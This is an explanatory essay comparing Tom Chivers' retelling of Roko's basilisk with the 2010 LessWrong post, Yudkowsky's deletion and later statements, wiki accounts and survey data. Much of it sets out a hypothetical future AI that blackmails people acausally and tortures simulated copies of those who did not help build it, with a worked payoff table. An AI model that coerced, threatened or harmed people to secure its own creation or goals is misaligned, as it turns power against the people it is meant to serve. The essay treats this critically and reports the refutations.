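# Roko's Basilisk in Tom Chivers' "The AI Does Not Hate You": The Book's Account Checked Against the Records

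## The book, the forum and what Chivers wrote about the basilisk

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future artificial intelligence would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the blog in 2009, deleted the post and banned the topic there for about five years. The British science journalist Tom Chivers (2019) retold the argument for general readers in *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a book about the community that grew up around the blog.

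LessWrong began as an offshoot of an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. Its core was the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind. People who took up these ideas came to call themselves rationalists (Chivers capitalises the word). Yudkowsky also had a research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked on how to build an AI far more capable than any human without causing a disaster. Yudkowsky, who ran the forum in 2010, therefore had a professional interest in the kind of machine Roko wrote about.

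The basilisk of myth kills with a glance. Science-fiction writers applied the idea to information, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* covers stories in which pure information works as a weapon against the mind or body. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image painted on a wall kills whoever looks at it. LessWrong users broadened the word further. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, an entry in the site's wiki, defines it as any information that puts people in harm's way simply because they have come across it. In that sense the basilisk is Roko's argument, since hearing it supposedly makes the hearer a target, but many people now use the name for the AI in the argument.

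"Information hazard" is a broader term than "basilisk". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* defines it as "a risk arising from the dissemination of (true) information". Published instructions for making a dangerous virus would be an information hazard, even though most of the people at risk would never have read them. A basilisk is an information hazard that endangers the person who reads it.

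### One book, several titles

Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the 304-page hardback in London on 13 June 2019, with the subtitle *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*. The main title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need neither hate nor love people to destroy them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The stock example is an AI that runs a paperclip factory and, being indifferent to people, turns everything within reach into paperclips. The AI in Roko's argument is instead very interested in people and in what each of them did before it existed.

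In the 2019 blurb, the publisher told readers they would learn why "we probably don't need to worry" about an AI that resurrects copies of our minds and tortures us for not inventing it sooner, and why they perhaps should worry about paperclips. A blurb is advertising, and Chivers may not have written it, but it is still a fair indication that the book explains the basilisk and then sets it aside.

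The UK paperback followed on 7 January 2021 under a new name, Chivers's *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021). Hachette, the parent company of the British publisher, sells it under that title in Britain at £10.99. American booksellers use the title too, so it is easily mistaken for a US-only title. The new blurb still mentions the paperclips but no longer mentions the tortured copies. In the host's biographical note for Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), a podcast episode with Chivers as guest, the new title comes first and the original follows in brackets. Goodreads, the readers' review site, lists a paperback called *The Rationalists*, and one bookseller dates an e-book with the 2021 title to June 2019, probably because the listing kept the date of the first e-book when the name changed.

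### How Chivers worked

Chivers came to the subject in 2014, when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, for the *Telegraph*. Some rationalists liked the review and emailed him, and he started reading the Sequences and Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Two years later he spoke to Yudkowsky for an article about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. A literary agent then suggested a book. Paul Crowley, a rationalist, mentored Chivers. Others, including Yudkowsky and Alexander, were wary of a journalist, and Chivers has described himself as on the fringe of the community.

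The fullest public description of Chivers' method is in *Book Review*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in October 2019. Aaronson writes that the book rests on in-person conversations with many notable figures in and around the community, and on the great mass of material online. Yudkowsky was an exception, since he "apparently" agreed only to answer technical questions, by Skype. Chivers thanked Aaronson in a comment under the review and did not correct the point. Decision theory, which Roko drew on, is a technical subject, but Yudkowsky's reasons for deleting the post in 2010 are much less obviously technical, so we can't assume that Chivers heard them from him in conversation.

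Chivers did talk to hostile critics. A Goodreads reviewer who signs as Gavin names three whose arguments he thought poor, including a "Gerard" who sees the movement as a money-making cult. David Gerard, a long-standing critic of LessWrong, helped to preserve the 2010 comments on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki. If Gavin means him, Chivers had access to someone who knew the original documents well, but a surname alone in a reader's review is weak evidence for that.

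Chivers was open about his sympathies. In the extract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), two months before the book was published, he credits the rationalists with making AI risk a mainstream concern, which he thinks is "a good thing". He also sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back on Yudkowsky and Bostrom as having saved the world.

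Reviewers mostly liked the result, and *The Times* chose it as one of its science books of the year. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, found it "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". In the *Spectator*, Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, called it "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". Aaronson thought it a triumph, and predicted that the main complaint would be an excess of sympathy. (Aaronson is himself a character in the book, which defends him over a row about feminism.)

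A Goodreads reader, Tom H., gave the book two stars and called it "half science reporting, half fan letter". His complaint about sources is more useful. He had the impression that Chivers usually took criticism of the rationalists' arguments from the same places as the arguments themselves. If Chivers did the same with the basilisk, the book would give the episode largely as LessWrong's members tell it.

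Insiders were fairly generous about the book's accuracy. One, who has moved in rationalist circles since before they had the name, wrote on Goodreads that Chivers was "surprisingly careful" to write only about things he understood, though he was often "close, but not quite right". The slips that LessWrong readers picked out are small. For instance, Chivers writes "UCLA Berkeley" for UC Berkeley, and he places on LessWrong a quarrel that took place in the comments on Slate Star Codex. The second slip matters more here, because checking the basilisk story largely means establishing who wrote what, where and when.

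### The basilisk passage

The basilisk passage takes some work to find. Barnes & Noble's contents list has 42 chapters in nine parts, and no chapter title mentions the basilisk. The book also has no index, according to the Gold Coast city libraries' record. The page numbers in the contents list seem to fit the original edition, since the chapter on feminism starts on page 214 and Aaronson cites pages 214–215 of his copy for the passage about himself.

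Two chapters seem most likely to discuss the basilisk. "The semi-death of Less Wrong", on the forum's decline, has room for only a brief account (pages 183–185). "Are they a cult?" has fourteen pages (197–210) and is in the part called "Dark Sides". The discussion could also be in the opening chapter on the rationalists (13–24) or the chapter on whether people could keep a dangerous AI in a box (100–104).

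Dan Elton, who listened to the audiobook and reviewed it on Goodreads in November 2019, mentions the basilisk together with the Aaronson row as two cases in which Chivers shows the rationalists being misunderstood. The Aaronson row is in "Dark Sides", and Elton's pairing is the one hint that the basilisk is there too. But he may have joined two things he remembered from different parts of the book, so the chapter remains unconfirmed, as do the length and purpose of the passage. The basilisk evidently did not strike every reader, since Aaronson and Wood review the book at length without mentioning it.

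Three sentences of the passage are available second-hand. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post of 8 July 2026, reproduces a piece by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, a critic of AI doom arguments, who quotes Chivers. Brown gives no chapter or page, and he begins with an ellipsis, so the passage starts earlier than his quotation. The wording is probably accurate, because the 2019 blurb has nearly the same phrase about a perfect copy of the mind and the same complaint that people were too slow.

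The three sentences contain five claims that a reader can check:

1. The AI offers a bargain, and people who work to bring it about "as fast as possible" escape punishment.
2. The punishment for everyone else is that the AI makes "a perfect copy of your mind" and tortures it for "billions of subjective years".
3. This counts as punishing you, because a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, and to make one is equivalent to bringing you back to life.
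4. The bargain is a form of blackmail, and the blackmailer is "a thing that doesn't exist yet".
5. The offence is "not working hard enough to make it exist".

"Subjective" years are years as the copy would experience them. A fast enough computer could run a simulated mind through a very long stretch of experience in a short time by the clock.

Chivers keeps some distance from the claims he reports here. He introduces the third with "The argument is that", and in the fourth he says only that the AI "may be" blackmailing you. He also calls the AI "the Basilisk", while LessWrong's wiki uses the word only for the argument. A reader who knew the idea only from these sentences could miss why it has that name.

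Brown's quotation omits a more important element. In LessWrong's summary, the AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it and then failed to help. Without that condition, hearing the argument would not be dangerous, and there would be no reason to keep quiet about it. Chivers may well state the condition in the text that Brown cut, so its absence from the quotation isn't evidence of a mistake.

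The quoted sentences also contain nothing about what Roko concluded from the argument, who was frightened by it, why Yudkowsky deleted the post or how journalists reported the story. Brown then discusses the ban and the nightmares some users reportedly had, but he cites a *Slate* article for the nightmares. It would be wrong to credit those statements to Chivers just because they appear next to his words.

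Whether Chivers blames the press is therefore unsettled. The case that he does rests on Elton, who writes that Chivers notes how rationalists were "unfairly maligned", "such as when Roko's Basilisk became a media sensation". This is a listener's paraphrase, and "media sensation" may be Elton's own phrase. In the passage that Aaronson quotes, Chivers complains that some feminist bloggers "weirdly" picked up a thoughtful comment and misrepresented it. He was willing to fault other writers for their treatment of rationalists, so he may have done the same over the basilisk. But that complaint concerns bloggers in a different row, and it does not show that he blamed newspapers and magazines for their coverage of the basilisk.

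Another reader, who already knew LessWrong and the basilisk, wrote in a December 2019 Goodreads review that Chivers's explanation was the clearest yet. This suggests that he goes through the reasoning rather than just mentioning it. His explanation could still be inaccurate, because a summary of a messy forum post can be clearer than the post by leaving things out.

That makes the book's notes important. They start on page 275 of 304 and fill fewer than thirty pages for all 42 chapters. Brown's quotation contains no note number, and it is still unknown what Chivers cites for the episode. A copy of the book would show whether the notes cite the post and comments of July 2010 or accounts from 2014 and later. A comment Yudkowsky wrote at the time is better evidence of why he deleted the post than an explanation he gave years later, when he had a public controversy to answer.

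## Roko's argument of July 2010 and the objections to it

Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010. Copies of the deleted post survive on other sites, as Carl Brown notes in a piece reproduced on West Coast Stat Views. LessWrong's wiki and RationalWiki both quote from its paragraph about punishment, but the title refers to a way out of a problem that Roko had described the day before.

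### The burden and the lottery ticket

In the earlier post, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), Roko argued that people who give heavily to the most efficient charities help billions of strangers a little, at the expense of a few people close to them. The strangers never notice, but friends, partners and children do, and they retaliate. As part of his evidence, he said that his own family relationships had suffered and that someone important in the movement to reduce existential risk (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) was under pressure from a partner to do less. He added that he knew of nobody who had given away 99.5% of their disposable income.

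The trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. As RationalWiki explains it, a donor firmly resolves to give any winnings to AI research and then buys a lottery ticket. In some branch a copy of the donor wins and donates the money, and this is supposed to count as the donor's share. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure". The expected donation is no bigger than with any other lottery ticket, so the scheme helps only if whoever judges the donor counts a donation made by a billionaire copy in another branch.

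According to RationalWiki, Roko's post combines the lottery scheme, bargains with unfriendly AIs in other branches, and the threat of punishment by a well-meaning AI. The core of the threat takes up one paragraph of the post.

### The threat, step by step

The AI in that paragraph pursues coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a very powerful AI: whatever humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. This is the machine that SIAI hoped to see built. With the explanations that the two wikis supply, the argument runs as follows:

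1. An AI pursuing CEV would do an enormous amount of good, so by its own standards it should exist as soon as possible.
2. Donations to reduce existential risk make such an AI more likely.
3. The AI may therefore have committed itself to punish people who knew about existential risks and gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes".
4. The threat works on people who can predict it. Those who have thought the argument through are better able to do so, which makes them better targets.

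Roko's own paragraph is about improving the chances of a good outcome. The point about speed comes from the wikis, and RationalWiki adds that speed matters because more than 150,000 people die every day that the AI does not exist.

In Roko's argument, people who ignore the whole subject get "a world of fun and plenty", while donors risk punishment. Roko guessed that the victims might be "the least generous half" of those now working to reduce existential risk, but his penalty for giving less than everything would apply to every donor he had heard of. Giving more out of fear would not reliably protect a donor either, because the AI is "even more likely to want to punish" someone who reasons that way.

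Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that it harms some people for a larger total benefit. This is a weak point in his argument, because CEV is meant to capture what people would want on reflection, which need not be the largest total benefit. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them would not deserve to be called friendly.

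### How a later agent could threaten an earlier one

Punishment cannot change a past act, and an AI that does not exist cannot send threats. Roko used timeless decision theory (TDT) to avoid both problems. Under causal decision theory, its standard rival, an agent considers only what its choice will cause.

LessWrong's wiki shows the difference with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it, even against an exact copy of oneself. But two copies will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. A TDT agent takes this into account and cooperates if both players use TDT and both know it.

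The same reasoning can also benefit a blackmailer. In the wiki's example, Alice lives before Bob and knows his source code exactly. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice can work this out before Bob exists, and if she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. The blackmail is called "acausal" because Bob has no physical influence on her.

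If Bob used causal decision theory, Alice would see in his code that he would not bother to punish her once she had decided. If he used TDT, he would treat his decision and Alice's prediction of it as linked. If he were not going to punish her, she would have foreseen that and kept her money.

Roko did not invent this kind of blackmail. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), a LessWrong post from March, describes a model that Yudkowsky had presented at an SIAI workshop. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him 10. Exposure would cost each of them 100. If the countess takes his threat as a settled fact, she pays, and the baron never has to carry it out. This result depends heavily on the model letting the baron make his response depend on what the countess does, while she can only pay or not pay.

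TDT was also unfinished. RationalWiki notes that Yudkowsky's paper on the theory put off formally stating its algorithm, and in July 2010 he was still waiting for "a better worked-out version".

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that Alice's money is worth 50 to Bob, and that giving it up would leave her 20 worse off. If she doesn't pay, Bob can punish her, which would leave her 100 worse off and him 5 worse off. Without a threat, she would pay nothing.

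By the time Bob exists, Alice has either paid or not. If she has paid, he already has his 50. If she hasn't, punishing her lowers his payoff from 0 to −5. Either way, he gains nothing by punishing her.

Bob can gain by committing to the punishment beforehand, if Alice can see the commitment. She would rather lose 20 than 100, so she pays, and Bob gets 50 without having to punish her. But this works only if Alice gives in to threats. If she never does, the commitment leaves Bob with −5, and he would have done better to leave her alone.

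| Bob's policy | Alice gives in to threats she believes | Alice never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| A real commitment, which Alice can see | 50 | −5 |
| A bluff, which Alice cannot check | 50 | 0 |
| A bluff, when Alice can read Bob's code | 0 | 0 |

*Bob's gain or loss in the invented example.*

Suppose Bob threatens many people and a fraction *p* of them give in. If he is really committed to carrying out the threat, he earns 50*p* − 5(1 − *p*) per person on average, which is above zero once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. So a fairly small share of people giving in could make the threat worthwhile, and those who refuse would suffer for it. But if Bob can tell the two groups apart, he has no reason to threaten the people who refuse.

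If nobody can check whether Bob is bluffing, a bluff earns him 50*p. This is more than a real commitment earns him unless everybody pays, because he avoids the cost of punishing people. If Alice can't inspect his code, she can work this out too, and then she has little reason to believe him. Roko's argument therefore works only if Alice knows Bob in detail, and in 2010 nobody could inspect the code of an AI that hadn't been written.

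### What commenters objected in 2010

Most of the LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected his argument. Their main objection, according to the site's wiki, was that an AI that already exists would see torturing people for their past decisions as a waste of resources. The wiki is not a neutral source on this, but RationalWiki's article, which mocks LessWrong throughout, also says that the deleted comments contained "extensive refutation".

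In his angry reply in the thread, Yudkowsky also argued that people should accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides but "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", because nobody gains by threatening a person who ignores threats. He thought this was obvious but conceded that it still needed a formal proof. A proof would also need a definition that separates blackmail from hard bargaining, and he didn't give one. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about a blackmailing AI knew enough detail about it to become a target, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

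RationalWiki also credits him with pointing out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. Such an AI might punish people for obeying the basilisk. This objection is a standard reply to Pascal's wager, and Roko himself endorsed it in 2020.

Readers of Armstrong's post had already argued about refusing to pay. One asked why the countess couldn't have already committed to never responding to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, so her refusal comes too late if the baron has already committed. On that view, people in 2010 were in a strong position, since they could refuse before the AI existed. But a third reader denied that the order matters, because an agent's source code already determines what it would do in each case. The discussion did not settle the question for blackmail in general.

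### Yudkowsky's technical reply of 2014

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on Reddit in 2014, which LessWrong's wiki quotes at length. He begins with the objection that the AI gains nothing by punishing people after the fact, but he finds it insufficient. His own theory was one of many that challenged the view that rational players always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. Most such challenges, he says, also cast doubt on the easy dismissal of the basilisk. A theory that allows a player to keep a bargain when he could cheat may also allow him to carry out a threat.

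He puts more weight on what the victim would have to know. Cooperation under TDT requires certain knowledge of the other agent, and "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail even if they tried. The AI would also much prefer to bluff, letting people believe in the torture and then not carrying it out, which is equivalent to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Two AIs with very strong knowledge of each other might be able to rule out such cheating if both badly wanted to cooperate, but a human has no motive to make that effort for a blackmailer.

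This is a good answer to Roko's scenario, in which the victims are people with only the vaguest idea of the AI. It doesn't prove that acausal blackmail is impossible between agents who can read each other's code, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it did. He also wrote that he was holding back other obstacles in case his reasoning had a flaw, so readers can't judge those.

Some objections need no decision theory. RationalWiki argues that an AI could not accurately reconstruct a long-dead person, because the necessary information would no longer exist. It also points out that people who don't regard a simulated copy as themselves need not fear for themselves when the AI tortures one. The novelist Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, argues that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people alive today have only a very indirect part in its existence, so it makes little sense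 to blame any one of them for the delay.

### Roko's conclusion and Chivers's paraphrase

Roko thought that if building a certain AI would lead to torture, people should decide not to build it rather than obey it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), a LessWrong post that introduced the wiki entry, quotes an exchange about this from the 2010 thread. A commenter called Gerard, presumably the David Gerard who later helped to preserve the comments, said that threats of torture would bring a mob to SIAI's gates rather than more donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives" on people who work to reduce existential risk.

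Roko objected to one proposed goal, and he was still willing to promise his lottery winnings to AI research. Yudkowsky later said something similar. In a statement quoted by RationalWiki, he says that if he had expected some design to torture people, "I would just build a different AI". The two men disagreed about whether CEV was such a design.

The sentences Brown quotes from Chivers keep the outline of Roko's threat and some of his caution, with "may be" where Roko wrote "may have precommitted". However, Roko's AI demands money, while Chivers's tells people to "work to bring me about". Chivers may have counted donations as work, but a reader of those sentences would not guess that Roko's post was about how much to give to charity.

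The kind of AI matters more, because Roko's argument against CEV depends on the AI being benevolent. He argued that if even a machine built to carry out humanity's considered wishes would torture its own supporters, there is something wrong with the plan. In the quoted sentences, Chivers mentions only "the Basilisk" and "a thing that doesn't exist yet", which could be any powerful AI, though he may identify it in the text before the quotation.

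It is harder to tell whether the copies in Chivers's account come from Roko. Roko's main paragraph does not mention them. It describes a future that is "a living hell" for many "current existential risk reducers", which most naturally means the same people, still alive when the AI arrives. However, RationalWiki reports that in the post the AI might simulate people, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the simulation. The copies therefore probably do come from Roko, although neither wiki quotes anything from him like "billions of subjective years". If the victims are still alive, the argument does not need the premise that a perfect copy of your mind is you, which is the only premise Chivers explains in the quoted sentences.

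## Why Yudkowsky deleted the post, and who was frightened by it

Nearly all the evidence on Yudkowsky's reasons comes from two messages he wrote on LessWrong in July 2010 and a long statement he wrote on Reddit in 2014. The reasons he gave in 2010 and 2014 overlap but aren't quite the same.

### From the post to the end of the ban

| Date | Event | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2010 | Roko publishes the post, and users reply | Written at the time; copies survive |
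| 24 July 2010 | Yudkowsky replies angrily and says he is banning the post | Written at the time; a screenshot survives |
| Within four hours | He deletes the post and the discussion, and leaves a notice | The notice dates from 2010, the figure of four hours from RationalWiki's later account |
| 9 December 2010 | Roko returns briefly and says he regrets having met these ideas | Written at the time |
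| About January 2013 | Yudkowsky opens a thread on Reddit where people may discuss the basilisk | RationalWiki's later account |
| August 2014 | He explains the deletion on Reddit | Recalled after four years |
| November 2014 | He tells LessWrong users to discuss the topic elsewhere | Written at the time |
| 5 October 2015 | A LessWrong post announces that the ban is no longer in effect | Written at the time |

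*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an academic article that treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, gives the day of Yudkowsky's reply in its reference list. The screenshot's file name has June instead of July, which must be a slip, because Roko had not yet written the post in June. The four hours in RationalWiki's account probably began with Yudkowsky's angry reply, though they could have begun with the post itself if Roko published it late one evening and Yudkowsky deleted it early the next morning.

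Yudkowsky does not seem to have banned Roko, who deleted his own posts and comments and left. The name "Roko's basilisk" came after the post was deleted, and its first known use is in a comment from February 2011. In the original thread, a user called jimrandomh had compared the idea to the deadly image in Langford's "BLIT", but for months people mostly called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post".

Moderators went on removing comments, and some users resented it. One of them, waitingforgodel, said he would raise existential risk by 0.0001% for every act of censorship on the site. According to RationalWiki, he planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. In December 2010 Yudkowsky removed a post, and waitingforgodel reported in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that he had carried out the threat twenty minutes later. He denied that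 this was blackmail and compared it to a law, which also changes people's incentives. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his advice about AIs that blackmail people.

By 2014 Yudkowsky was enforcing the ban more loosely, and his motives had apparently changed. He sounded sick of the subject rather than afraid of it. He had recently thrown some people out of LessWrong's Facebook group for what he considered stupid comments, including mockery of the basilisk. Then the webcomic xkcd mentioned the idea, and LessWrong users discussed it at length in *Todays xkcd*. Yudkowsky wrote there that the thread had survived because he was "feeling too lethargic to delete it", and that the official policy was still that people should "go talk about it somewhere else". He joked that future superintelligences would condemn people who discussed the basilisk to an eternity of forum posts about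 it.

RationalWiki dates the end of LessWrong's ban to October 2015. Its source is *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, in which Rob Bensinger wrote only that the ban "isn't in effect anymore" and that moderators might still delete poor discussions, so the ban could have ended some months earlier. It lasted at most a little over five years.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in July 2010

Yudkowsky opened his reply by quoting Roko's remark about someone at SIAI who was having nightmares. He then called Roko an idiot and told him, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering blackmail. He wrote that such thinking was "the only possible thing" that would give them a motive to carry out the threat.

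In Roko's argument, the threat works only on people who can predict it. A public post could help more people predict it, so on that view deleting the post was a practical precaution.

Yudkowsky said he deleted the post to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving "distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail" against people foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He immediately added that he doubted anyone knew enough to do that.

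Even so, he took some version of the danger seriously. In a closing note for readers who thought he sounded crazy, he wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He also complained that people could be clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" and still not keep quiet about it. He very likely had Roko's thought in mind, although he called the post stupid immediately afterwards.

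This still falls well short of accepting Roko's argument. Roko's blackmailer was the benevolent AI that SIAI hoped to see built. Yudkowsky wrote about "distant blackmailers" in general and never agreed that the benevolent AI would be one of them. He said instead that it would probably act to cancel out the effects of blackmail, so that no other superintelligence would have a reason to try it.

In the notice he left after deleting the post, Yudkowsky wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it "even if all issues discussed failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". The word "hopefully" suggests that he was not certain the whole idea was nonsense.

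### What he said in 2014

Yudkowsky made his Reddit statement in 2014, though some accounts date it to 2015. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* dates a comment of his in the same thread to 4 August 2014, and that November users of *Todays xkcd* were linking to his replies there and praising him for admitting a mistake. The later date probably comes from Bensinger's post, which quoted the statement in October 2015 and brought it to many more readers.

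In the statement, Yudkowsky says that he "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and deleted the post. He was shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. He says it never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He dismissed that part automatically and reacted to the whole class of similar ideas, one of which might turn out to work. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since nobody could benefit from reading about any of them.

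Much of this fits what he wrote in 2010. He ignored the part about CEV and wrote about blackmailers in general, and his indignation is obvious. He was also consistent about the missing knowledge. On 20 July 2014, he commented on the blog Marginal Revolution that a victim would need more technical detail about the AI "than anyone on Earth including me knows", which is nearly what he had told Roko.

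Yudkowsky's 2010 and 2014 accounts differ over what was supposed to be dangerous. In 2014 he said he had been "afraid some unknown variant" might be a hazard, and that Roko's own version was obviously wrong. But in 2010 he wrote that Roko "just did something" that might increase superintelligences' motive for blackmail, so he was worried about the effect of that particular post, and he only hoped the issues it raised were false. He may well have been thinking of variants too, but he didn't say so, and readers could reasonably conclude that Roko's post itself had frightened him.

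Users argued about this under Bensinger's post. One user, V_V, reasoned that Yudkowsky believed in powerful future AI, some form of utilitarianism, and a decision theory that allows acausal bargains. V_V thought anyone with those views should have found Roko's argument correct, and asked whether Yudkowsky was lying when he denied that he did. This reasoning is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because he had said in his first reply that people should ignore acausal blackmail. The argument fails for anyone who follows that advice, even if they accept all three premises.

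Others estimated how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that the argument could work. Bensinger said he would be greatly surprised to learn that Yudkowsky gave even a 5% chance that a quick fix would make it work on humans, and he thought anger was a larger reason for the ban. Another user guessed that Yudkowsky gave about a 10% chance that some version would work, and asked how anger could explain a ban that lasted for years. Anger explains the capital letters and the deletion that night well, but such a long ban needs some further reason, such as a lasting worry about variants of the argument or later irritation with mockery.

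V_V and Bensinger also disagreed about whether deletion made sense on Yudkowsky's own terms. V_V argued that if a proposed AI design might end in blackmail and torture, people should discuss the flaw publicly so that nobody builds it, and that LessWrong was then the main place for such discussions. Bensinger replied that public discussion would expose more people to the danger if it was real, and was hardly needed if it wasn't. V_V answered that Roko had no private channel that reached every possible builder of AI, and no particular reason to trust SIAI with the problem. V_V's argument is stronger, at least if Roko believed what he wrote, because Roko wanted SIAI to change its goal for AI and could hardly build support for that without discussing the problem openly.

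Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake". He seems to have mostly regretted the shouting and the attention it drew. He still defended the principle that people should not publish ideas that might harm readers.

None of this can yet count for or against Chivers, because the sentences that Carl Brown quotes from the book end before the deletion. Yudkowsky apparently agreed to answer only technical questions for the book, so Chivers probably relied on written sources for Yudkowsky's reasons. If he used only the Reddit statement, his account would lack the worry about giving superintelligences a motive, which is the strangest part of the 2010 comment and the one critics remember. If he wrote that Yudkowsky believed Roko, he went beyond both the Reddit statement and the 2010 comment.

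### The people who were frightened

The best-known victim is a person at SIAI who wished to remain anonymous. Roko wrote that this person was "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". Roko was an intern there at the time, so he was in a position to know. But his post can't have caused the nightmares, because he was reporting something that had already happened. According to RationalWiki, people at SIAI were discussing something like the basilisk before he posted.

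Yudkowsky's notice is the only other statement from that July about harm to particular people. He wrote of "readers", and the plural suggests he knew of somebody besides Roko's colleague, but he gave no number or details. Later retellings sometimes describe a nervous breakdown, but neither man mentioned one. In 2015 a LessWrong user who seemed to know about the case referred to "the person who was hideously upset by the basilisk", as if there had been one serious case.

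RationalWiki also reports that some commenters complained that Roko had put them in greater danger merely by telling them about the argument. One user who had read the post before it disappeared wrote that it seemed dangerous, and that Roko had seemed to agree after some discussion. But most of those who replied to Roko rejected the argument.

In December 2010, Roko himself wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." His regret went beyond the basilisk, since he also wished he had never seen the link that first led him to think about transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings through technology). He put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500, which is a small risk for most purposes but a large one if the harm is prolonged torture.

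Later reports of distress are harder to count. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea that LessWrong refused to discuss. The editors received those emails themselves, but they don't say how many came, and they were openly hostile to LessWrong. They add that some people felt serious distress even when they were fairly sure the idea was silly, so fear is poor evidence that someone believed it.

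Clear statements of belief are rarer. Michael Anissimov, who had been SIAI's advocacy director but had since left the organisation, wrote in December 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. The LessWrong user Gwern reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and found it funny that outsiders described the victims so confidently without knowing any.

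The only figures come from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), which included the question "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" RationalWiki reproduces the answers:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No anxiety | 1,275 | 79.4% |
| Some anxiety, from people who say they worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Some anxiety, without that qualification | 142 | 8.8% |

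About one in five of the 1,606 people who answered had therefore felt some anxiety. This is more than Gwern's "only a few" suggests, but the question was so broad that a reader who felt uneasy for a minute in 2010 would answer yes, and so would one who lost sleep for months. RationalWiki's editors go too far in seeing "ongoing concern" in the result, since the question was whether people had *ever* been anxious. The respondents were also self-selected, and by 2016 many could have met the idea in the press rather than on LessWrong.

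These records support the claim that a few people were badly upset and a larger minority had felt some anxiety, but not that rationalists in general believed the argument or lived in fear of it. Chivers makes neither claim in the quoted sentences.

A better count is probably impossible. The original thread survives in copies, but moderators later removed many other comments, leaving pages of "comment deleted" markers, so nobody can now work out how much of the discussion was fearful or dismissive. According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions were generally full of counterarguments. Removing them made the site's users look more convinced than they were and took the refutations away from the readers who most needed them. The ban also distorted the evidence in the other direction, because people who believed that talking about the basilisk was dangerous had good reason to say nothing.

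## How wikis and the press retold the episode

A few months after Yudkowsky deleted the post, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor seems not to have known what the idea was, and wrote only that there was "apparently" an idea so horrible that knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and that Yudkowsky kept deleting posts about it. The editor added, "Yes they really do believe that," inferring the belief from the deletions and Yudkowsky's comments.

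The paragraph later grew into a separate article. LessWrong still banned the topic, so RationalWiki was for several years the main place to look it up. In November 2014, a user of *Todays xkcd* noted that RationalWiki's page was at the top of Google's results.

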